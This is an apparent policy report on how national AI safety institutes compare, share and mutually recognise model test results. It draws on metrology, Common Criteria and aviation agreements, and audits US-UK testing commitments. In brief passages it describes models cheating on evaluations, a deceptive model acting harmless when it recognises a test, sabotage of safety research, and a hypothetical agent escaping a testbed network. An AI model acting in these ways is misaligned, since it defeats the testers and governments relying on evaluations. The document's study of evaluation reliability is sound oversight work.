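They should also read some logs from tasks on which they agree, because both may have made the same mistake. On another task in that exercise, both models failed all ten attempts. In the case the testers examined, the model could not download a file that the testers could open in a web browser. If two institutes had the same fault, their results would match but would not show whether the model could do the task. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts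 and 40% of the other's, although a better model might have worked around some of them.

After correcting a fault, the institutes should rerun every affected task on both sides, including those the model had passed. They should also decide in advance when to exclude a broken task. If they kept looking for errors until the scores matched, they could create the agreement themselves.

It may be worth looking for other causes of disagreement after the largest error is corrected. In the pilot's corrected mathematics results, the American score of 96.4% was still 1.6 points above the British one. If the institutes' published margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, the gap is about two standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent samples. The British institute had used different worked examples in its prompt, which may be the reason.

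The pilot's report sets a good example by giving Singapore's score before and after the correction, which shows readers how much a small technical difference mattered. In both 2025 exercises, the institutes withheld which model had received which safety score. That is reasonable when the purpose is to improve methods, and it may make developers more willing to cooperate. But a government using the results to decide about a particular model needs the models' names, at least in a confidential version.

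For joint tests, the participants could add these terms to the illustrative annex:

1. Plan. Before a joint test, the Participants intend to agree in writing on the question, the model version and all the settings.
2. Records. Within five working days of the last run, each Participant intends to send the other a record of every attempt. The record gives the task number, the result, the tokens used, the reason the attempt ended and any known fault.
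3. Logs. Each Participant intends to let the other's named staff read the full logs of tasks on which the results differ, and of a random sample of the rest.
4. Corrections. A Participant that corrects a fault intends to rerun all affected tasks and report the scores before and after.

The records are much less sensitive than the logs. A list of task numbers and results is enough for the calculation above and does not reveal the questions or the model's answers, so the institutes could exchange records even for a test whose contents are secret. For a cyber test, the partner's staff may have to read the logs on the host's machines, with any export permission already in place. For an unreleased model, the developer's consent should cover both records and logs. If it covers only the overall score, the institutes may be unable to investigate a gap between their results.

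## Deciding when to accept a partner's test results

An institute that receives a partner's scores and records still has to decide how far to rely on them, even if the two share a testbed. Two governments can use the same simulated network and each act only on its own results. A government can also rely on an ally's finding without having seen the ally's testbed. The US memoranda on AI with Britain, Japan and South Korea do not appear to provide for mutual recognition, in which one country accepts test results or certificates produced in another.

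### Ways to use a result

The most cautious option is to treat the result as information. If a partner reports that a new model can take over a company's network, the institute can warn its government and start its own test, even if it cannot yet check the finding.

A government can also repeat a random sample of the tasks in its partner's test. If a scoring fault affected 20 of 200 tasks, a sample of 40 would include at least one faulty task about 99% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 89% of the time. If the fault affected only four tasks, a sample of 40 would miss all of them about 41% of the time. These figures assume that staff recognise a fault when they see one.

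Finally, the institute can accept the result instead of running its own test. This saves the most money and time, but the institute inherits any mistake its partner made.

Whether to accept a partner's result should depend partly on what the partner found. A log of a successful attack is good evidence that the model can carry one out, once someone has checked that the model did not cheat. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because the testers may have written a poor prompt or set the token limit too low. An institute can therefore act quickly when a partner reports a dangerous capability, but it should be slower to accept a report that a model lacks one.

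Before accepting a partner's test result, an institute needs to know what the partner measured, with which settings and how uncertain the score is. Good access to a model lets the partner run the test, but it is not enough reason to trust the result. In September 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published the same month, sums up the problem with relying on such pledges. Batalis's *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) recommends reading AI tests as scientists read experiments, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports.

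### Measurement institutes

National measurement institutes, which maintain each country's standards for quantities such as mass and length, have recognised one another's work since 1999. The International Committee of Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up their arrangement, the CIPM MRA. According to CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards* (1999), it works as follows:

1. A committee of experts chooses a "key comparison" that tests the main techniques in a field. Several institutes then measure the same quantity, in some cases by measuring the same object.
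2. The committee uses their results to set a reference value.
3. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes how far each institute's result was from that value, with the uncertainty of the difference at a 95% level of confidence.
4. Each institute declares which measurements it can make and how accurately. It also has to show how it controls quality, either through outside accreditation or through another system that its peers review. Peers may visit the laboratory.
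5. Regional organisations and a joint committee check these declarations against the comparison results before adding them to a public database.
6. The other members recognise the institute's certificates for the measurements listed there.

If an institute's result differs significantly from the reference value and nobody resolves the difference, the database records the discrepancy. The institute must then withdraw the affected service or declare a larger uncertainty. In 2003, the CIPM extended this rule to inconsistencies found in supplementary comparisons, which cover needs that the key comparisons do not.

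The CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA) began with institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations. By January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). It creates no binding obligations and does not necessarily extend to a country's regulators. The institute that makes a measurement remains solely responsible for it. An AI arrangement could copy these limits. The American side already knows the system well because NIST designed the arrangement's database.

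### Security certificates

The Common Criteria are international standards for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A manufacturer sends its product to an approved laboratory, which examines it against written security requirements. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, more than 30 countries accept these certificates without repeating the evaluation.

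Some Common Criteria members issue certificates and others only accept them. Cyprus joined as a "certificate consuming" member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Members assess a country's certification body before recognising its certificates, and reassess it periodically.

The standards have seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, with higher levels requiring a more thorough examination. The original arrangement of 2000 recognised certificates up to EAL4. Its replacement, which took effect in September 2014, generally recognises them only up to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. The main exception is certificates that follow a collaborative protection profile, a shared set of requirements for one type of product.

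After 14 years, members of the Common Criteria arrangement chose to accept a narrower range of each other's evaluations. The Management Committee's *Vision Statement* explains that evaluations had to be more standardised to produce comparable and reproducible results, without severely affecting products' prices or delaying their release. Thorough examinations probably depended too much on each laboratory's judgement for other countries to accept them on trust.

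AI institutes would face the same difficulty. Testers use little judgement when software scores a set of questions under a common plan, but the result of an attempt to get around a model's safeguards depends almost entirely on the expert making it. Institutes should therefore begin by accepting partners' results from simple, standardised tests, although governments learn less from these about the most serious risks.

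### Aircraft

Aviation regulators rely on each other for decisions that affect passengers' lives. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designed in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies those designed in the EU. Each must approve the other's aircraft before airlines under its authority can use them. The two sides signed an agreement in 2008 to avoid duplicating most of this work. According to EASA's *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Union*, it took effect on 1 May 2011 and formalised trust that the two sides had built over years.

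The text, available as the FAA's *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, is legally binding. Each side has to accept the other's findings on terms set out in annexes. The FAA's *Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, the annex on aircraft design, limits how much the second regulator may do:

| Kind of approval | Limit on the second regulator |
|---|---|
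| Acceptance | No involvement, application or fee |
| Streamlined, for a basic change that needs only new paperwork | 4 working hours, within 15 working days |
| Streamlined, for a basic new design | 8 working hours, within 20 working days |
| Non-basic | 25% of the actions in a full certification |

The agreement also has safeguards. The regulators may take part in each other's internal quality checks, and they exchange information on accidents. If they cannot settle a dispute over a finding, either side can suspend acceptance of it with 30 days' notice. In an emergency, a regulator can act immediately to protect safety, then inform the other within 15 days.

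The FAA and EASA were increasingly relying on each other's aircraft certifications, and in February 2016 they approved a plan to reduce the second regulator's involvement. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which the FAA had certified, then crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. Regulators grounded the fleet, and EASA analysed the aircraft for more than 20 months, although the FAA was still the main certifying authority. The FAA published its final approval of the modified aircraft in November 2020, but EASA completed an independent assessment before allowing flights to resume in Europe.

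In January 2021, EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced the agency's role in projects the FAA had approved. "We have stopped this trend," Ky said, according to AIN (2021). EASA would examine American designs more closely and pay more attention to human factors, such as how pilots respond to an aircraft's systems. The change also applied to Canadian and Brazilian designs, according to Air Freight News' *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*. EASA stayed in the agreement, which preserves each side's right to set its own level of safety protection.

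Part of the risk comes from delegation. Both regulators let manufacturers or other approved people make some findings, and the agreement gives these the same validity as the regulators' own. GAO notes in its comparison of the two systems that the 737 MAX accidents raised concerns about how the FAA oversees manufacturers. An institute that accepts an ally's AI results could likewise rely on a contractor or the model's developer without realising it. An AI agreement should cover only tests that the partner ran itself, or name the contractors whose work also counts.

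The aviation annex limits how much a regulator may recheck, because its purpose is to save time and fees. An AI agreement should instead require a minimum amount of rechecking. Staff who never repeat a partner's tests will gradually lose the ability to judge them, and they may not notice if the partner's standards fall.

### What recognition would require for AI

Institutes would need a reference model that all of them could test, much as laboratories measure the same object to compare their results. An open-weight model is the best choice, because every institute can keep an identical copy that no developer can change. But an institute that tests an old model well may do badly with a stronger one that needs different tools or much higher token limits. The institutes should therefore replace the reference model at least once a year.

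Suppose three institutes test the reference model with a common prompt and score it at 60%, 61% and 62%. Each score has an uncertainty of ±3 percentage points at 95% confidence, which covers chance variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. Their average, 61%, becomes the reference value, with an uncertainty of 3/√3, or about 1.7 points. A fourth institute later runs the same test and gets 55%, also ±3:

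Deviation = 55 − 61 = −6 points

Uncertainty of the deviation = √(3² + 1.7²) ≈ 3.5 points

The deviation is larger than its uncertainty, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the fourth institute cannot find the fault, it can stop offering this test to partners or declare a larger uncertainty, which would have to be at least ±5.8 points for its score to be consistent with the reference value. Partners could still use its results to detect a large jump in ability between two models, but not a difference of five points.

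In metrology, an institute whose result is far from everyone else's is probably wrong, but that does not hold for AI tests in which each institute writes its own prompt to find out the most a model can do. For those tests, the reference value should be the highest score that passes a check for cheating, not the average.

Partners would also need a common task set, which they would have to keep secret and update. NAAIMES recommends numbering versions so that a change in the first digit marks a significant redesign. A partner using version 2.1 of a test could then accept results from version 2.3, but not from version 3.0.

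Accrediting testers would be harder, because AI testing has no established accreditation system like the one for measurement laboratories. Peer review is a practical substitute, and the CIPM arrangement already permits it. Staff from one institute could visit another, watch a test from start to finish and review its records. They should also ask about the institute's relationship with the model's developer, which ISED wants evaluators to disclose. NPR reports that outside evaluators face conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess.

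Each accepted result would need a clearly stated uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. If a government planned to require extra safeguards at 85%, it could not tell from this result whether the model's true accuracy was above or below that threshold. The government should ask for a larger test before relying on the result.

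Results would also need an expiry date. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that AI governance needs continuing evaluation rather than occasional tests. Because a developer can update a model the day after a test, acceptance should end when the developer changes the model or its safeguards, or when new tools or higher token limits could make the model more capable. For reassuring results, 90 days is a reasonable maximum even if nothing appears to have changed, because outsiders may discover better ways to use the same model. A warning should stay in force until a new test gives good reason to withdraw it.

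The model a company submits for testing may differ from the one it releases, even if both have the same version number. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal for outside testing before release, acknowledges that it is difficult to verify that the two closely match. For an important result, the partner should repeat a few tasks on the released model.

### Whether AI testing is ready

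Many specialists question how reliable AI test results are. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become more variable as testers move from single models to systems of several agents. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing methods are poorly suited to agents. Agents are the systems that most need testing, because they can carry out attacks by themselves.

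Tests of how a model chooses to behave have further problems. In July 2025, UK AISI criticised tests for "scheming", which means secretly doing things a model's developers do not want. Many of the tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless this way, and recommends giving outside testers deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. If two institutes tested such a model, both could wrongly conclude that it was harmless, and their agreement would make that conclusion more convincing.

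The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members agreed that tests should have clear objectives, be repeatable in principle and include estimates of uncertainty. They had not agreed on how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to models, or on whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. The Network's later guidance does not cover how to interpret results, which a government relying on a foreign test most needs to know.

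Partners have reason to start anyway, because other fields did not wait for perfect methods. The CIPM arrangement began in a transitional mode, using comparisons that institutes had carried out since about 1988, about 11 years before they agreed to recognise one another's measurements. Comparisons also improve methods, as when the Network's pilot exposed the faults behind Singapore's low mathematics score.

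Waiting also has drawbacks. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI is improving faster than people's capacity to check it, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that imperfect tests are much better for policy than no evidence. Allies without access to an unreleased American model may have little evidence except a partner's result.

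The critics give good reasons to delay broad mutual recognition, but not to delay comparisons, which do not oblige anyone to accept a result. AI institutes began comparing results only in 2024. They may not need 11 years, because they can repeat a software test in days. But they will have to keep checking as models change. South Korea and Singapore have already moved on to joint tests of whether agents leak data, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

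For now, an institute could treat a partner's results as follows:

| Partner's result | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| Score on a common question set, marked by software, for an open-weight model | Accept after successful comparisons, with regular checks |
| Successful attack on a simulated network, with a full log | Act on the warning, then repeat part of the test |
| Failed attack on a simulated network | Repeat the test with different prompts and higher limits |
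| Finding that a model does not scheme or that its safeguards hold | Treat as information |

Treating the last two results cautiously is expensive, and an ally without access to the model may be unable to repeat a test. In that case, it should tell its government plainly that the reassurance comes from a partner and that nobody else has checked it.

The participants could add these terms to the illustrative annex:

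1. Reliance. Each Participant intends to treat the other's results as information, except for kinds of test on a list that both have approved. Neither expects its government's regulators to follow the list.
2. Comparisons. The Participants intend to test the same reference model every six months and exchange their scores and uncertainties. A Participant with an unexplained deviation intends to withdraw the test from the list or declare a larger uncertainty.
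3. Checks. Each Participant intends to repeat at least one in five of the tests it accepts.
4. Expiry. Acceptance ends after 90 days, or earlier if the model, its safeguards or the test changes significantly. Warnings remain in effect until a new test justifies withdrawing them.
5. Suspension. Either Participant may stop accepting results at once by giving written reasons. Both then intend to review earlier results that the same fault could have affected.

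The suspension term is stricter than the one for aircraft, under which findings made before a suspension remain valid. That rule protects airlines that have already bought the aircraft. A fault in an evaluation harness may have affected months of earlier scores, and a government could still be relying on them.

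## Keeping the agreement working and checking whether it was carried out

Rules for accepting a partner's results are useful only while both institutes keep testing, and a partner can stop cooperating without leaving the memorandum. The United States paused work on its Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain in December 2025, less than three months after signing it, because of a trade dispute.

### Disputes about other subjects

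British officials confirmed the pause on 16 December, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025), which reports that Washington was unhappy with Britain's approach to digital regulation and food standards. Britain blamed American demands for trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Felix's *US pauses UK tech prosperity deal as trade frictions resurface* (2026) quotes an X post by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said the United States hoped to resume work after Britain made "substantial progress" on its commitments in the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade arrangement. None of the complaints reported in these three articles concerned AI testing.

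Kratsios's condition is similar to the clause in the White House text on when the deal starts, so the United States could argue that the deal had never started and that the ministerial working group was not yet due. In May 2026, a member of Parliament asked what progress the government had made in setting up the group. In a reply of 5 June, recorded in UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), the minister said that ministerial discussions with the US administration were continuing, including on joint initiatives in the deal, but did not mention the group.

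Work under the US-UK tech deal has restarted only in part. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* relays a February 2026 Financial Times report that officials had begun to discuss civil nuclear technology and a joint fusion summit. *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, adds that the AI and quantum parts were not moving. Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) still described the revival as partial in late October.

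Two disagreements remained, over online safety rules and Britain's Digital Services Tax. The tax is 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The Trump administration considers such taxes unfair to American companies and has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce them. Kirkwood writes that in August Britain was reportedly willing to discuss the tax. A testing institute has no power to settle either dispute, so it could wait indefinitely for a deal that depends on resolving them.

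The two institutes kept working together despite the pause, on activities that didn't require the 2025 deal. CAISI hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego in the month of the pause, and it tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July 2026.

The smaller partner usually has more to lose from a pause. BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, a think-tank analysis, argues that Britain needed the deal to show it was still attractive to partners after leaving the European Union, while the United States saw Britain as one partner among many.

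An ally can reduce this risk by having the institutes sign the testbed annex themselves, under a memorandum that does not mention trade. The annex could also state that the parties do not intend disagreements on other subjects to interrupt testing. A president could ignore that sentence, but officials could use it to argue for an exception.

The annex should also include a procedure for suspending cooperation. The 2025 deal only has one for ending it, so a government can stop work without using the 180-day notice period. The new procedure would require written notice that lists the suspended activities and sets a date for reviewing the decision. Unless the pause was due to a security problem, tests already under way would continue for up to 30 days, which would be long enough to finish most runs and exchange the records.

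### Changes in the American centre's mandate

The US AI Safety Institute's purpose changed when it became CAISI in June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce announcement, Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure.

Much of the testing continued. The TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre founded under its original name, brought together experts from agencies including the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to CAISI.

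The new mandate matters more when choosing which risks to test. NIST says the centre will focus on "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. UK AISI works on these too, but it also studies less established risks, such as a model sabotaging AI safety research. The American centre may not join an ally that wants to test for sabotage. Cyber tests are a safer basis for a long agreement because they fit both institutes' mandates.

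The centre's leadership has been less stable than its testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that Chris Fall became director the same month and resigned three months later, and that Arvind Raman took over as acting director. A Commerce official cited in the report that CNA relayed in October said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to move senior staff closer to the White House to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

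UK AISI has also changed directors. Adam Beaumont held the post in December 2025, and Henry de Zoete held it by September 2026. The memorandum should therefore identify each side's contact and deputy by post rather than by name, and each institute should tell the other within a few days when its contact changes.

A more serious problem arose in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out the President's executive order of 2 June. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross asking them to let the centre publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter shows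 that he took the report seriously, but it does not independently confirm it.

The halt was either short or incomplete. On 23 July, CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment with UK AISI. It also completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in mid-June. Both models are Chinese, so the administration may have allowed reports on foreign models while withholding those on American ones. Losing reports on American models would affect allies most, because the strongest models are American.

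The executive order may restrict results for longer than the halt did. According to Budd's letter, the order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring advanced models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Before a joint cyber test, an ally should ask whether its results would become part of this process. If so, the ally needs an agreement on classified information as well as a testbed memorandum.

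For unclassified tests, the illustrative annex already gives a partner ten working days to comment on a draft. It should also treat a missed deadline as no objection. Otherwise, an order that stopped one institute from publishing could also delay the other's results indefinitely. An ally that published without a reply from the American centre would still risk annoying Washington, so it should tell the centre the publication date in advance.

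### Unequal roles in joint tests

A partner can take part in every test and still be unable to run one by itself. Adan and colleagues examined this problem by using published reports and summaries to code the roles of the Network's ten institutes in its three published exercises. They recorded who designed the tests, who ran the models, how each institute got access and what credit it received. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, so there are 29 records. "Other work" in the table includes writing tasks, translating them and analysing results.

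| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Role not recorded | Ran models | Ran models |
| Canada | Role not recorded | Other work | Other work |
| European Union | Role not recorded | Other work | Ran models |
| France | Role not recorded | Other work | Ran models |
| Japan | Role not recorded | Led | Other work |
| Kenya | Role not recorded | Other work | Other work |
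| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| South Korea | Role not recorded | Other work | Ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Other work | Did not take part |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it, but Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs. In the July 2025 exercise, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. Canada translated and analysed the Cantonese and Farsi material in February 2025 and the Farsi material in July. Since Canada is a rich country, a lack of money alone probably does not explain why some members have no recorded runs.

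The division of work may have made errors harder to correct. Kiswahili was one of the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable that July. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the mistakes but did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their records whether this arrangement caused the errors.

The evidence has other limits. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records give no role. An institute with no recorded runs may have run models without the report mentioning it, or may have preferred to specialise in languages. Three researchers coded the roles and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not publish a statistical measure of their initial agreement.

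The same study looked at 12 evaluation projects in Africa. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computers or access to models were at most partly independent. However, the study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so this finding partly follows from its definition.

Bilateral work can hide the same inequality. The assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI credits the tests to both institutes together, so an outsider cannot tell which institute ran which test. Joint reports should state who wrote the tasks, who ran the models and who scored the answers. Governments would then know whether they were paying for the ability to test models independently or only to take part in someone else's project.

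Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models and computers. They also recommend written terms for access that last several years. These are reasonable aims, but the owner of a secret test may refuse to give every partner a copy. A partner without a copy could run a less sensitive part of the suite on an open-weight model, using its own machines. Its staff would get practice running and repairing tests, and the owner would keep its most valuable questions secret.

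Another of their conditions is that participants can keep using the datasets and tools they helped to build. This conflicts with the illustrative annex, which requires the User to return or delete everything at the end of a loan. That requirement is fair for borrowed questions but not for a task the User wrote from scratch. The annex should let the author of a new task keep a copy and use it elsewhere, as long as this does not reveal the Owner's material.

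### Overlapping agreements

Allies now discuss AI risks in several groups with different members, and new groups keep forming. In September 2026, a Canadian minister convened a meeting of like-minded countries on AI safety, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international call to control the most advanced models, according to the Cabinet Office. The same month, the British and American defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

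Britain also plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", not yet agreed, that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

| Channel | Members | Best use for a testbed |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the European Union | Common methods and scoring rules |
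| Bilateral memorandum | The United States and one ally | Loans, joint tests and detailed records |
| Five Eyes | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Sensitive reports |
| Defence partnership | The British and American defence ministries | Tests of military systems |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet settled | Political commitments on disclosure |

The overlap could cause trouble after an incident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a network that Britain has lent to the American centre. The illustrative annex would require the two institutes to notify each other within 24 hours. British officials might also report the escape through Five Eyes, and the proposed compact could add a duty to disclose it more widely. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to Five Eyes, so if the only written account were a secret Five Eyes report, the institutes could not simply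 forward it to other members, such as Japan or South Korea, which might be running the same software.

The institute that discovers an incident should first send a short unclassified warning to everyone who uses the testbed. Classified details can follow through a narrower channel. Each document should show which agreement it was shared under and who can permit wider sharing, so that staff do not have to guess whether a test log from one partner may go to another.

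Duplication also wastes time, especially at small institutes that send the same few experts to every meeting. A bilateral memorandum should adopt the Network's methods where they exist and add only the terms the two partners need. If the partners depart from a Network method, they should record why, because other members may have the same problem.

### What happened to the 2024 commitments

The April 2024 memorandum between the United States and Britain is the best agreement to audit because it has had more than two years to produce results. The table uses the commitments in the UK government summary.

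| Commitment | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shared approach to evaluations, including infrastructure | Common tests of Kimi K3 and shared work on the Network's guidance, but no published plan for infrastructure | Partly done |
| At least one joint test on a publicly accessible model | Llama 3.1 405B in 2024; Kimi K3 in 2026 | Done |
| Joint technical research | Joint reports on test methods and results, with little sign of research beyond testing | Partly done |
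| Explore staff exchanges | No published account of an exchange or of talks about one | Not documented |
| Share information across their activities | Joint assessments in 2024 and 2026, but no public account of routine sharing | Partly done |
| Similar partnerships with other countries | The Network, and separate agreements with several allies | Done |

The institutes met the commitment to a joint test within eight months by testing Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore. Their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 went further than the summary required, but they do not count towards the commitment because neither model was public at the time.

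UK AISI's published posts include no other joint evaluation by the two institutes alone between the o1 report of 18 December 2024 and the Kimi K3 report of 23 July 2026, a gap of 19 months. During that time, the United States contributed analysis to the Network exercise of February 2025, in which Britain led the cyber tests, and both institutes took part in the Network's later discussions. They may also have worked together privately, since both were testing models from the same developers.

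The Kimi K3 assessment is the best evidence of a shared approach. Besides the simulated network, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. To publish one set of scores under both names, the institutes had to agree on methods and on what the results meant, but they could have done this without sharing infrastructure. Neither has explained whether CAISI had its own access to the British network.

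Joint research is harder to judge because the institutes never set a minimum. The reports on joint tests contain useful findings about methods, so it would be unfair to rate joint research as "not done". But the summary also included a commitment to advance scientific knowledge of the most advanced models, and UK AISI's published research from 2025 and 2026 lists companies and universities as partners more often than it lists the American centre.

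The institutes promised only to explore staff exchanges, so the lack of a public account of any exchange does not show that they broke the promise. In May 2024, UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco, which brought British staff closer to American developers but was not an exchange with the American centre. The 2025 deal again lists talent exchange as a goal, so either the first attempt had not led to a lasting programme or the governments wanted to expand one.

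Information sharing counts as only "partly done" for a similar reason. Writing joint reports requires some sharing, but the reports do not show whether the institutes also exchange unpublished results, failed tests or warnings. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from Britain for a time. The request did not clearly depart from the 2024 summary, which includes a promise to share information but not to give access to models.

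Both governments carried out the last commitment, to form similar partnerships with other countries, although some of these agreements only loosely resemble the memorandum. Britain formed partnerships with Canada, Australia and Germany, and the United States included AI testing in its deals with Japan and South Korea. The American deals emphasize standards and innovation more than safety. Britain's partnership with the French research institute Inria does not count because it began in February 2024, before the memorandum.

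The clearest result in the audit comes from the only commitment with a number in it. A new memorandum should set a few more minimums and require a short public statement each year that gives:

- The joint tests that the institutes began, finished and cancelled.
- The days on which each institute used the other's testbed.
- The number of staff who spent at least a month at the partner institute.
- The number of incidents that each institute reported to the other, and how long it took to report them.

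Publishing these figures would not reveal any test questions or the scores of unreleased models. The institutes could still choose trivial tests to meet a target, so the statement should also describe one decision that the joint work informed.

Someone outside the institutes should check the statement. In Britain, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee regularly reviews the country's economic agreements with the United States. Its latest inquiry, *UK trade with the US*, took evidence until May 2026 on what the agreements had delivered, including the technology deal. In the United States, GAO has audited how the State Department reports non-binding agreements, so it could plausibly review a testbed memorandum if Congress asked. The minister's vague reply about the working group shows that reviewers need to ask a specific question and have a specific record to compare with the answer.

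### Fragility and flexibility

Events since 2024 support two opposite views of non-binding agreements. One is that they are too fragile. The United States paused the 2025 deal over taxes and food, and Britain had no legal remedy. The two institutes' main published joint tests stopped for 19 months around the change of administration. A developer or smaller ally that planned its work around regular joint tests would have been badly let down.

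The other view is that flexibility kept the cooperation going. The 2024 memorandum began under President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. In July 2026, the institutes were still testing models together, although the United States had a new president and Britain had a different governing party. Both institutes had changed their names, and the American one had a new mandate. The governments did not have to renegotiate a treaty after each of these changes. If the memorandum had contained binding promises about AI safety, the Trump administration might have withdrawn from it.

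The second view is more convincing for joint tests, but the evidence for it is limited and comes mostly from one unusually close pair of allies. In the 2026 test, both governments wanted to know how dangerous a new Chinese model was, so they might have tested it together without any memorandum. When their interests diverged that September over who should see new American models first, the existing texts gave Britain little protection.

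A binding agreement would not have solved every problem either. The binding agreement on aircraft lets one regulator stop accepting the other's findings, and no agreement between governments can make a private developer hand over a model. Binding terms are most useful where one broken promise could do lasting damage, such as promises to protect secrets or pay for harm to outsiders. A non-binding annex with clear numbers is probably enough for choosing tests, lending machines and comparing scores.

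An ally should still be able to run tests without its partner for a while. Britain could keep testing through the 19-month gap because it had its own simulated networks, staff and arrangements with developers. An ally that relied on the United States for all of these would have had to stop.
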